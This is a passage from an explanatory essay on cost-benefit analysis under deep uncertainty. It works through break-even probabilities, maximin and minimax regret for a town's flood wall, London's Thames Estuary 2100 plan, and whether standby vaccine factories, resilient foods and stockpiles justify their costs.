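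The inputs are a bigger source of error. Martin and Pindyck found no estimates of what it would cost to prevent a severe pandemic, so they used 2% of consumption as a best guess. They gave bioterrorism the same probability as nuclear terrorism. One author had put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on an American city within ten years at about 50%, and others at about 5%, so Martin and Pindyck took the middle of the corresponding yearly rates. With the lower rate, averting nuclear terrorism would be worth only about 1.1% of consumption when η is 2, so at a cost of 3% it would fail even the ordinary test.

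Their result for pandemics is much more robust. With η = 2 and the other inputs unchanged, preventing a severe pandemic would belong in the best set even if it cost 13% of consumption, more than six times their guess. They called all these numbers rough and meant them mainly as an illustration.

Weitzman's problem also arises in this model. With Martin and Pindyck's inputs, expected welfare is minus infinity and the method can't rank anything when η is higher than about 4.3. That threshold is within the range of 2 to 5 that they cite.

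### When is a project small enough to judge alone?

Martin and Pindyck accept that the ordinary test works for a single dam. The extra height on the town's wall costs $40 million, or 0.004% of a year's consumption in a country that consumes $1 trillion. Even the Dutch programme to strengthen dikes nationwide, at up to €23 billion by 2050, costs less than 0.1% of national income a year. Neither project makes people noticeably poorer, so neither changes the value of other projects.

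Whether cost-benefit analysis breaks down depends on the size of the project as well as the size of the disaster. Governments could make pandemics less likely or less deadly, though few could prevent them entirely. In Martin and Pindyck's model, halving the chance of a catastrophe is worth slightly more than half as much as eliminating it. A vaccine programme costing $10 billion a year would take about 0.01% of world output. Officials could judge that programme by itself unless the world was also spending heavily to avert other catastrophes. They would still have to decide how much poorer a pandemic could make people, and how much more a dollar would then be worth to those people.

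## How should one choose when no probability can be defended?

An official can sometimes decide whether to build a defence without knowing how likely the disaster is, by working out how likely it would have to be for the defence to repay its cost.

### The break-even probability

The *break-even probability* is the yearly chance of disaster at which a defence exactly pays for itself. For a defence that lasts indefinitely, it is

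break-even probability = discount rate × cost / loss prevented in the disaster

The extra height on the town's wall costs $40 million and prevents a loss of $1 billion. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even annual probability is 0.03 × 40 / 1,000 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 833.

The town's engineers need to settle their disagreement about the chance of a flood only if their estimates lie on opposite sides of 1 in 833. If one thinks the chance is 1 in 200 and another says 1 in 600, they should both vote to build. If they say 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, they should both vote against building.

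The threshold moves with the other assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None (3%, property only) | 1 in 833 |
| Discount rate of 1.5% | 1 in 1,667 |
| Discount rate of 7% | 1 in 357 |
| The flood also kills 15 people | 1 in 1,011 |
| The flood also kills 100 people | 1 in 2,017 |
| New building raises the loss to $1.5 billion | 1 in 1,250 |

The American judge Richard Posner used the same method on much larger disasters. His 2004 book *Catastrophe* argued that asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism all deserved more attention than they were getting, according to *The Big One*, a review by Parson (2007). In a talk reported by the American magazine Reason, Posner imagined a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans. At $7 million per life, plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering, the loss came to $1 quadrillion. The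 federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. That would be the right amount if the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 500,000, but Posner thought the chance was much higher.

This is a good way to make a government's assumptions visible, but it assumes that the $2 billion removes the whole risk. If it removes only a tenth, the implied chance is 1 in 50,000. Even if the attack is far more likely than that, whether the government should spend more depends on how much the next billion would reduce the risk, which is again the marginal return.

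Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains when a break-even calculation is enough. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should go ahead, even if they can't say which part of the range is likelier. The method fails when the benefits could be either above or below the cost. Suppose the town's experts can say only that the large flood has a yearly chance of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 300, and the calculation favours building only at the higher figure. That figure is plausible, since Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, reports that the Army Corps of Engineers had put the yearly chance of the 2005 New Orleans flood at 0.33%.

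### Rules that don't need probabilities

The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where we can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where we can't. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under uncertainty, though Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that they do not agree on how to handle catastrophes.

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. *Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. The difference in cost is the regret, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the town, with expected flood damage converted to present value at 3%, the figures are:

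| | Cost if 1 in 10,000 | Cost if 1 in 300 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the extra height | $40.0m | $40.0m | $36.7m |
| Don't build | $3.3m | $111.1m | $71.1m |

Both rules favour building the extra height. The worst possible cost is $40 million with it and $111 million without it. Building it wastes about $37 million if it proves unnecessary, while leaving it out wastes about $71 million if it proves necessary.

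Maximin is cruder than minimax regret, which at least takes account of how much money a mistake would waste. If the town looks at what could actually happen instead of at averages, the worst result of not building is a $1 billion flood, so maximin would favour the extra height even if it cost $900 million and the chance of the flood were one in a million.

Someone willing to give each of the two figures a probability of being right can compare expected values. Building is the better choice if the higher figure has at least a 34% chance of being right, since 34% of $71.1 million about equals 66% of $36.7 million. The town may find it easier to judge whether 1 in 300 has a one in three chance of being right than to estimate the flood's probability from nothing.

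The trouble with minimax regret is that the answer depends on who writes the list of scenarios. Suppose the experts had first given 1 in 600 as their higher figure. Not building would then cost at most $55.6 million, a regret of $15.6 million, and the rule would be not to build. If one consultant then adds 1 in 300 to the list, the rule switches to building, however little anyone believes the consultant. An opponent of the wall can switch it back by adding a scenario in which soft ground triples the cost to $120 million, because the regret from building is then $116.7 million if the flood turns out to be a 1-in-10,000 event. Under expected value, a far-fetched scenario can also have a large effect, but only if its stakes are large enough to offset its small weight.

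Sunstein considers the principle of insufficient reason, which gives every possibility equal weight, essentially arbitrary. In the town's case, the decision depends on whether equal weight is given to yearly chances or to return periods, though both choices express the same ignorance of where in the range the truth lies. If every yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 300 is equally likely, the average chance is 1 in 583, and the town should build. If every return period between 300 and 10,000 years is equally likely, the average chance is 1 in 2,766, and it shouldn't.

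*Info-gap analysis*, which *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* credits to Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before an option becomes unacceptable. Suppose the town's best estimate of the chance is 1 in 1,000, and it wants the combined cost of building and flood damage to stay below $60 million. Without the extra height, the town meets this limit as long as the chance is no higher than 1 in 556, which is 1.8 times the estimate. With the extra height, the cost is $40 million whatever the chance, so building is more robust.

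But if the town sets its limit at $35 million, building fails from the start, while not building succeeds as long as the chance is no higher than 1 in 952. The town's choice of limit can therefore reverse the ranking. The method also needs a best estimate, which can't be defended if no probability can. It works better when there is a reasonable central estimate and the doubt is about how far to trust it.

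### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research institute, is a procedure rather than a rule for choosing an option. Analysts begin with a plan that somebody favours and simulate how it performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan to address them, and run the simulations again. Finally, they show officials what each version costs and where it still fails, and the officials choose.

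We can do a very small version for the town, using four yearly chances (1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 300), three discount rates (1.5%, 3% and 7%) and two possible losses ($1 billion and $1.5 billion). The extra height pays for itself in 14 of the 24 combinations. It fails in all six where the chance is 1 in 10,000, and three of the other four failures occur at the 7% rate.

The 24 combinations are useful because they show which assumptions affect whether the extra height is worthwhile. Whether the loss is $1 billion or $1.5 billion seldom matters, so the town shouldn't pay for a better survey of property values. It should try to find out whether a probability of 1 in 10,000 is credible, and look for a plan that wastes less money if it is. The extra height is worthwhile in 14 of the 24 combinations, but this doesn't mean it has a 14 in 24 chance of being worthwhile, because another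 set of assumptions would give another count.

There isn't much evidence yet on how such methods perform in practice. *Adaptive planning for pathways through uncertainty*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, cites a 2021 review that found only 37 case studies of these methods in infrastructure planning. About 80% of them described what planners could do rather than what they had done.

### Paying to decide later

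Suppose the town has yet to build the low wall. For an extra $5 million, engineers can give it foundations strong enough to carry the extra height later. Without them, raising the wall would mean starting again. Suppose too that ten years of work on old flood deposits and other towns' records will show which of the two probabilities is right. The town can then add the height for $40 million if it turns out to need it:

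| | Cost if 1 in 10,000 | Cost if 1 in 300 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the extra height now | $40.0m | $40.0m | $36.7m |
| Never build it | $3.3m | $111.1m | $71.1m |
| Strong foundations now, decide in ten years | $8.3m | $63.2m | $23.2m |

The third plan has the smallest possible regret. It also has the lowest expected cost if the chance that the 1-in-300 estimate is right is between about 9% and 58%. So townspeople can disagree widely about that chance and still agree on the foundations. Economists call the benefit of being able to choose later *option value*.

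If the flood is a 1-in-300 event, waiting ten years to add the extra height exposes the town to expected losses of $28 million. American guidance on regulation from 2003, which Sunstein quotes, suggests that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lack data, but adds that delay has costs. Sunstein points out that an agency without enough information to make the decision usually doesn't have enough to calculate the cost of delay either.

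The $5 million spent on the foundations is also wasted if the town learns nothing in the ten years. It would learn very little just by watching the river, because even if the annual chance of a flood is 1 in 300, there is a 97% chance that none will occur in a decade. The plan makes sense only if the town pays for research that can distinguish between the two probabilities. People learn more by waiting when the danger grows gradually and they can measure it, as with the rising sea.

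### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London relies on 330 km of walls and embankments and on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that has kept storm tides out of the city since the early 1980s. The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, reports in *Taking an adaptive approach* that the defences along the estuary protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion.

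When the agency began planning for the rest of the century, nobody could say how far the sea would rise. Its planners used a central estimate of 90 cm by 2100 and a worst case that they first put at 4.2 m and later reduced to 2.7 m. The worst case changed which long-term option looked best but not what London needed to do first, so the planners did not have to choose between the two estimates. They drew up several sequences of works, with each step tied to the height of the water. In one, engineers would raise smaller defences after a rise of 20–30 cm, turn the barrier's gates beyond their normal closed position after 60–70 cm, and improve the barrier itself after 80–90 cm.

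The agency published the plan in 2012. It checks how the estuary is changing every five years and updates the plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the current deadlines:

| By | What must be ready |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Some walls downstream of the barrier 30–60 cm higher; a decision on the barrier's future |
| 2050 | Some walls upstream about 50 cm higher |
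| 2070 | An improved or new barrier, or flood storage; downstream walls a further 100–150 cm higher |
| 2090 | Some upstream walls a further 50 cm higher |
| 2120 | A barrier with a second set of gates, and locks for ships |

If the sea rises faster than expected, the required heights stay the same but the deadlines come sooner. Seven options for the barrier remain open, and four of them have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Since a new barrier would probably go further downstream, the agency wants to secure the land for every option until it chooses one. Like the town's foundations, this keeps a later choice open. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* takes the same approach in advising developers that they can adapt riverside defences now so that someone can raise them later.

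The plan doesn't protect every area against the worst case. In the marshes of the outer estuary, where there is little property, the agency will mostly keep the defences at their current height and let the risk of flooding grow.

The first full update came in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040. The original plan had favoured two options for the barrier, but a new economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together, so the agency confirmed that it would keep every option open. If it had committed to one in 2012, it might now be building something it no longer preferred.

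Keeping choices open is still expensive. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion. This is about 50% more than the 2012 estimate, because of inflation, defences that are wearing out faster than expected and better knowledge of their condition. The main government grant for flood defence won't cover the cost.

The barrier itself may not last until 2070. It needs time out of use for maintenance, so Brand and Haigh, who worked on a tool for projecting closures, give an upper limit of 50 closures a year on average. In August 2026, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* relayed a Financial Times report in which unnamed officials said that London may have to replace the barrier between 2050 and 2060. They expected it to reach 50 closures a year by 2035.

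If they are right, the plan has a timing problem. The agency allows 30 years from choosing an option to having it in operation, so a barrier needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 required a decision by 2020. Doing the work 20 years earlier would also raise the present value of its cost by about 80% at a 3% discount rate. An adaptive plan saves money by postponing the big decision, but the warning signs have to appear early enough to leave time to build. The planners watched the sea closely, but wear on the gates may determine when a barrier is needed.

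### When should the worst case decide?

Maximin means planning around the worst case. Sunstein (2020), a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, writes in *Maximin* that it is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, because it would probably leave people worse off. But he accepts it in some circumstances.

The philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, made sense when the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and could hardly accept the worst result. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, turned these three conditions into a precautionary principle for public policy. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would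 give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

The town's extra height doesn't fit these conditions well, because the town's experts have some idea of the probabilities and $40 million is a lot for a town to give up. The conditions fit better when a cheap precaution would prevent ruin, but such a precaution usually passes a cost-benefit test anyway. A $1 million measure that prevented the same $1 billion flood would break even at a yearly chance of 1 in 33,333. Sunstein finds maximin attractive in four circumstances, and he says that in two of them the precaution may pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists redundancy among the main objections to such principles, and the objection seems right for cheap precautions.

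Maximin makes a difference when precaution is expensive and nobody can put even rough limits on the probability of disaster. Sunstein is most hesitant about maximin in these cases, because eliminating the worst case may impose huge costs or sacrifice huge benefits. He gives the example of a new technology whose possible harm and possible benefit both run to $900 billion or more. Banning it avoids the worst disaster but also gives up what he calls a potential miracle, to which maximin gives no weight.

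Gardiner also limits his principle to realistic threats, because people can imagine a catastrophe resulting from almost anything. But deciding that a threat is realistic is already a rough judgement about its probability.

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, go further and argue that nobody can avoid using one. A town that turns down the extra height acts as if the flood had less than a 1 in 833 chance, even if nobody on the council has thought of a number. Sunstein quotes a reply from the philosopher Jon Elster, who says you could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asks whether anyone would act on it.

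Elster is right that a number extracted in this way may be worthless, and the probability implied by a choice doesn't justify the choice. But the Bayesian argument is still useful for catching inconsistencies. Suppose the town rejects the extra height and then spends $20 million on strengthening the low wall, which would prevent 30% of the damage in the same flood. Strengthening the wall pays only if the flood is more likely than 1 in 500, while rejecting the extra height makes sense only if it is less likely than 1 in 833. No probability supports both decisions. Unless the town couldn't raise the other $20 million, it could have bought more safety for its money.

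Bayesian reasoning also shows how much the evidence should change people's minds. Suppose the town starts out thinking that 1 in 300 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be right, and then learns that its records show no such flood in a century. A century without a flood has a 72% chance if the flood is a 1-in-300 event and a 99% chance if it is a 1-in-10,000 event. The probability that 1 in 300 is right therefore falls from 50% to 42%, still above the 34% at which building pays. It would take about two centuries without a flood to change the decision. The result depends heavily on the starting odds, though, and someone who began by giving 1 in 300 a 30% chance of being right would have been against building all along.

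Being cautious about one danger can also create another. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that because every option carries risks, a rule requiring a town or country to take precautions against all of them would forbid every choice, including doing nothing. The Environment Agency warns, for example, that closing the Thames Barrier too often leaves too little time for maintenance and makes it less reliable. If it were closed at every threatening tide, the gates might then fail in a major storm. The agency therefore plans to raise the walls upstream and let higher tides into the city. It also intends to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, although this will increase the risk in parts of west London.

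Maximin can't be used to decide how often to close the gates, because the worst case is a flooded London whether they close often or rarely. The agency has to judge how much each extra closure raises the chance that the barrier fails, and compare that with the flooding the closure would prevent.

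## Do preparations for a worse pandemic or a global food failure pass the test?

Nobody can pool records of worldwide pandemics or harvest failures as a hundred towns could pool their flood records. Researchers have instead used hundreds of smaller epidemics to estimate the chance of a much larger one. They have almost no comparable events from which to estimate the chance of a worldwide food failure.

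### From old epidemics to a yearly chance

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and drugs had cut many of them short. For the 182 with good enough figures, they calculated an *intensity*, the number of deaths per year for every thousand people in the world. This was 5.7 for the 1918 flu and about 0.3 for Covid-19, which they used only for comparison.

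The epidemics' intensities follow a generalised Pareto distribution, the curve that statisticians fit to extreme floods, with a shape parameter *ξ* of about 1.4. The power law for the sea at Hook of Holland had a *ξ* of only 0.11. Among the most extreme epidemics, one ten times as intense as another is only about five times rarer.

This curve gives the share of epidemics that reach a certain size. To turn it into a yearly chance, Marani and colleagues also needed to know how often epidemics start, which has varied ninefold since 1600. They kept the shape of the curve from the long record and took the frequency from 2000 to 2019. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, combine the two in a formula that comes to

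*P* = 7/20 × 0.38 × (1 + 1.41 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.41)

where *P* is the chance, in a given year, of an epidemic with an intensity of at least *i*. Seven of the 20 years had an epidemic, 38% of epidemics in the old record were above the threshold for the curve, and the last part is the share of those that reach *i*. For Covid-19 that share is about 7%, so *P* is just under 1%.

| Intensity | Deaths a year among 8 billion people | Yearly chance |
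|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (Covid-19) | 2.6 million | 1 in 105 |
| 1 | 8 million | 1 in 230 |
| 5.7 (1918 flu) | 46 million | 1 in 790 |
| 17.8 (1918 flu, highest estimate) | 142 million | 1 in 1,800 |

These figures are less certain than they look. Marani's original 2021 abstract gave a return period of 400 years for an epidemic like the 1918 flu (95% range 332 to 489), while the corrected paper gives 879 years (730 to 1,081). The ranges don't overlap because they allow for errors in the old death counts but not for a mistake in the calculation, the kind of error Ord and colleagues warned about. Seven epidemics in 20 years is also a small count, so the true rate could be anywhere from less than half that to about double.

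Other methods give much higher numbers. Glennerster, Che and colleagues compare several in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*. One, based on flu epidemics since 1700, gives an average of 720,000 deaths a year from flu alone. Another, which simulates how diseases spread between regions, gives 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory diseases and a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 at least once every 50 years. The formula above implies only about 240,000 deaths a year if no pandemic exceeds the highest estimate for 1918. Expert estimates of the average therefore differ by a factor of ten, apart from any disagreement about how bad the worst pandemic could be.

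### Is the tail too fat for an average?

When *ξ* is above 1, the average is infinite unless the possible values have an upper limit. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) found the same pattern in 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 but the average was 4.9 million, because a few plagues account for most of the deaths. They estimated *ξ* at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52.

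In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) conclude that nobody can forecast the average of a fat-tailed variable, and that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when it depends on such a forecast. They want governments to plan for the extremes, with Dutch dikes as a model.

But when Cirillo and Taleb capped the death toll at the world's population, they got a finite average of about 7 million per epidemic. The raw average of 4.9 million was therefore about 30% too low.

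*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) showed that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. The finite average is no reason to expect fewer deaths, because with Corral's figures and a cap of 8 billion deaths, the average is about 14 million, twice Cirillo and Taleb's. A government still has to check whether its decision depends on the cap.

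### Standby vaccine factories

It took about two years from the detection of Covid-19 to make enough vaccine for 70% of the world's people. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan attribute most of the delay to the time factories needed to increase production after regulators approved the vaccines. They therefore asked what it would be worth to have the factories ready beforehand.

Glennerster and colleagues expect pandemics to cost the world $712 billion a year. Deaths account for 73% of this, with each valued at $1.3 million, a world average far below the American figure. They estimated lost output from five outbreaks and assumed that lost schooling would rise in proportion to it. They capped pandemic intensity at 17.8 and used a discount rate of 4%.

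A line fitted to only five outbreaks predicts that Covid-19 would cost 1.2% of world output a year, when it cost 3.6%, and that the 1918 flu would cost 4.7%, when it cost about 2%. These errors matter less than they otherwise would because deaths make up so much of the total loss.

The programme would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year after that. It would add capacity for 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, several times what the world needs, because much of it would be set up for vaccines that turn out to fail. With it, the world could vaccinate 70% of people in six months, about seven months sooner than if governments started building only when a pandemic arrived. Glennerster and colleagues count only the next pandemic that is at least half as intense as Covid-19, and assume that vaccines can prevent half of the harm that other measures don't prevent.

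| Present value | With standby capacity | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $785bn | $246bn | $539bn |
| Cost, after renting out idle factories | $50bn | $15bn | $35bn |
| Net benefit | $735bn | $231bn | $504bn |

The extra spending returns about 15 times its cost. Their equations also show which pandemics that return comes from:

| Intensity of the pandemic | Share of the benefit |
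|---|---|
| From half of Covid-19's to Covid-19's | 7% |
| From Covid-19's to the 1918 flu's | 38% |
| From the 1918 flu's to the cap | 23% |
| At the cap | 32% |

Epidemics no worse than Covid-19 account for about 27% of expected losses but only 7% of the benefit, because most of them are too small to set off a worldwide vaccination campaign. That 7% is still about $38 billion, just enough to cover the extra cost. The rest of the return depends on pandemics worse than Covid-19, and more than half depends on pandemics at least as intense as the 1918 flu.

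The last row is the least believable. It assumes that factories would run normally, and that vaccines would prevent the same share of harm, while a disease was killing more than 140 million people a year. But the programme would pass even without that row, which makes up a third of the benefit, because the net gain would still be about $330 billion.

Other changes alter the size of the gain without reversing the decision:

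| Assumption changed | Net gain over building later |
|---|---|
| None | $504bn |
| Pandemics half as likely | $293bn |
| Vaccines prevent 30% of remaining harm, not 50% | $288bn |
| Discount rate of 6% | $328bn |
| Discount rate of 2% | $1,045bn |
| No cap short of human extinction | $1,255bn |

Pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer before building in advance became the worse choice. A pandemic like Covid-19 would then come about once in 2,100 years, which is hard to believe given that one happened in 2020. So the disagreement about the probability of extreme pandemics matters a good deal for how much to build, but very little for whether to build.

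For how much to build, we need the marginal return. Glennerster and colleagues give results for three sizes:

| Capacity, courses a year | Cost up front | Net gain | Net gain per extra dollar up front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | $30bn | $303bn | $10.10 |
| 24 billion | $60bn | $504bn | $6.70 |
| 45 billion | $113bn | $705bn | $3.79 |

Even the last step is worthwhile on these figures. However, they are based on a constant price for factories, which a programme that large might push up.

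Drug companies won't build this capacity on their own. Early in 2021, a year's capacity for one course of Covid-19 vaccine was worth about $5,800 to society, while the vaccines sold for $6 to $40. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, because a country with its own factories leaves more of the scarce doses for everyone else. But the United States would gain about $61 billion from building its own share even if no other country did, so it doesn't need to wait for a treaty.

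### Faster vaccines and engineered diseases

Developing the vaccine faster would also save time. Governments and companies have adopted a goal of having one within 100 days of identifying a new disease. Immunization Economics' *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024) summarises a model in which meeting that goal would have prevented 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Adding more factories and stronger health systems raised the figure to 11 million.

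In that model, the factories and health systems together add only 2.7 million to what speed alone achieves. This doesn't contradict the case for factories, because a vaccine that arrives nine months earlier also gives ordinary factories nine more months to produce it. The two approaches partly replace each other, so a government that pays for both should not add up their separate benefits.

A vaccine could also be ready before the outbreak. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, reports modelling by Imperial College London in *New study shows all-in-one coronavirus vaccines could save millions of lives* (2025). In the model, a stockpiled vaccine against the whole group of viruses that includes SARS and Covid-19 could have prevented up to 65% of Covid-19 deaths in the first year. The stockpile would help only in a pandemic caused by that group, so if one pandemic in five were of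 this kind, its expected benefit would be a fifth of what the Covid-19 figure suggests. Factories are slower but can make vaccines against other diseases too.

Engineered diseases would make the historical record less useful. Marani and colleagues' curve describes natural outbreaks, so it can't show how often someone will release a disease on purpose or how deadly a designed disease could be. Unlike a natural hazard, an attacker could also look for gaps in the defences, release a disease in many cities at once and choose one that existing vaccines don't stop.

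CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) argues that the ability to make vaccines quickly would help deter and respond to such attacks. If so, the danger they add strengthens the case for vaccine factories. Doubling the frequency of pandemics in Glennerster and colleagues' model raises the net gain from $504 billion to $749 billion. But this holds only if a vaccine works and arrives in time. Masks and clean indoor air would be worth more against a disease that does most of its damage in three months, since they work from the first day against anything that spreads through the air.

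### Years of failed harvests

A food failure on the same scale would probably require something to dim the sun. In 1815 the Indonesian volcano Tambora threw so much sulphur into the upper atmosphere that cold ruined harvests the next summer in parts of Europe and North America. The volcano researchers Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani estimate the chance of another eruption of that size this century at about one in six, or roughly 1 in 550 a year.

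A nuclear war could be worse. Soot from burning cities might rise above the rain clouds, where nothing would wash it out for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that hunger could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

Scientists disagree about whether the soot would rise that high. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires after a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock and other researchers replied that the team had assumed too little fuel and had stopped the simulated fire too soon. Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki did not, so the two real cases don't settle the question.

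*Resilient foods* are foods that people could produce in large amounts with little sunlight or in a colder climate. Farmers could plant potatoes and other hardy crops nearer the equator. Coastal countries could grow seaweed. Paper mills could switch to making sugar from wood, and factories could grow edible bacteria on natural gas.

The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce modelled the value of preparing such foods in 2016, counting planning, research and development as the preparations. They assumed a chance of about 1% a year of losing a tenth of the world's food production, and expected such a loss to kill about 500 million people. They used wide ranges for inputs that had no published figures. At the top of the resulting range, saving a life cost $400, compared with the few thousand dollars per life that the best charities in poor countries spend.

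The 1% figure looks rather high. If it were right, the world would have had only a 13% chance of getting through the past two centuries without such a loss, though nuclear weapons have existed for less than half of that time. If only an eruption like Tambora's could cause the shortage, at 1 in 550 a year, the top of the range would rise to about $2,200 a life, which is still cheap.

The cost matters even less. Suppose the preparations cost $100 million, or $3 million a year at a 3% discount rate, and the chance of famine is 1 in 1,000 a year. If saving a life is worth $1.3 million, the preparations would have to save about 2,300 people in the famine to justify their cost, a tiny fraction of the 500 million deaths.

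The result therefore depends mainly on whether the preparations would save many people who would otherwise die. That assumption also has the least evidence, since nobody has fed a country this way in a famine. About a third of the calories in the world's crops go to animals, so the world could replace a tenth of its food without new technology if farmers fed fewer animals and the people who needed the grain could afford it. Denkenberger and Pearce's estimate of 500 million deaths holds only if this mostly wouldn't happen. But governments that hoard grain, as several did when they banned rice exports in 2008, may also hoard sugar from paper mills.

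After a nuclear war, the factories might also lack electricity and gas. The case for resilient foods is strongest for a large eruption that leaves industry and trade intact, when a tested design for converting a paper mill might save several months. A plan for sharing existing food could matter just as much and would cost very little. A 2022 model by Denkenberger and colleagues adds the possibility that civilisation never recovers. Including it makes the preparations look still better, but there is even less evidence for it.

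### The cost of staying ready

Walls need repairs, but vaccines expire, machines seize up and trained staff leave. For a defence that needs upkeep, the break-even calculation becomes

break-even probability = (discount rate × cost of building + yearly upkeep) / loss prevented in the disaster

Standby vaccine factories would cost more to maintain than to build. Building them would cost $60 billion, while upkeep of $5 billion a year until the next pandemic has a present value of about $87 billion. Glennerster and colleagues assume that capacity wears out at 8% a year, so less than a fifth would remain after 20 years without maintenance.

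Their total is much lower because they expect to recover 70% of these costs by renting the factories to makers of ordinary vaccines. If nobody rented them, the extra cost of the programme would be $138 billion instead of $35 billion, and the return would fall from 15 to about 4.

The return looks even lower at the prices in actual contracts. The European Union has agreed to pay about €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million doses. At that price per dose, reserving capacity for all 24 billion courses until the next pandemic would cost about $450 billion, so the programme would return only about 1.2 times its cost. A worldwide programme could probably get a better price than the first buyers did. But the figure of 15 is a best case, and it would make sense to start with the smaller programme and see what the capacity costs.

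Paying for capacity doesn't guarantee that it works. The American company Emergent BioSolutions had a contract to keep a factory in reserve, but contamination prevented it from supplying the vaccine it was meant to make during Covid-19. Glennerster and colleagues recommend using reserve factories to make other vaccines between pandemics, partly because this would show whether the factories still work.

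In 2006, worried about bird flu, California bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals and stockpiled 50 million N95 masks and 2,400 ventilators. The programme cost more than $200 million. In 2011, with a budget deficit of about $26 billion, the state stopped funding storage and maintenance, which saved at most $5.8 million a year. The mobile hospitals were gone when Covid-19 arrived.

The $200 million was already spent by 2011, so the state only had to decide whether to keep paying for upkeep, which was about $8 million a year in today's money. If a pandemic like Covid-19 has a 1 in 105 chance each year, and a life is worth $14.2 million, the upkeep would pay for itself by saving about 60 lives in such a pandemic. Covid-19 killed more than 100,000 Californians. The hospitals might have saved fewer people than their number of beds would lead one to expect, because they needed doctors and nurses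 who were already busy, and several American field hospitals treated few patients in 2020. But even if the hospitals had saved no one, the ventilators and masks would have justified the upkeep by saving about 60 people.

The federal government gave out about three-quarters of the N95 masks in its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 it had about 12 million, while officials thought the country could need 3.5 billion masks in a year.

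Maintaining preparations looks wasteful in quiet years, though a decade without a pandemic is only weak evidence that the risk is low. IPPS, the secretariat that tracks progress towards faster vaccines, warned in its *100 Days Mission* (January 2026) that the political and economic foundations of preparedness had weakened, only five years after the world was in the middle of a pandemic.

### Preparations with an everyday use

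A stockpile is cheaper to maintain if somebody uses the stock before it expires. Suppose a health service stores 100 million masks that cost 50 cents each and last five years. If it throws them away when they expire, replacing them costs $10 million a year. If its hospitals need 20 million masks a year anyway, they can use the oldest masks in the store, and the service can replace those with new ones. The stockpile then adds only the cost of storage and of buying the first 100 million masks a few years early.

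Food stockpiles and convertible factories also differ greatly in cost. Enough grain to feed everyone for a year would cost more than $400 billion at $250 a tonne, before the cost of silos and spoilage. Buying it quickly would also raise prices for people who are hungry now. A paper mill that could switch to making sugar costs much less to keep ready, because it sells paper in the meantime.

An everyday use also makes a budget cut more noticeable. Nobody in California depended on an empty mobile hospital, but people would complain if the state closed a laboratory that tested for flu every winter. That testing would justify part of the laboratory's cost even if the next pandemic never came, so its value depends less on how likely a pandemic is, which experts can't agree on.

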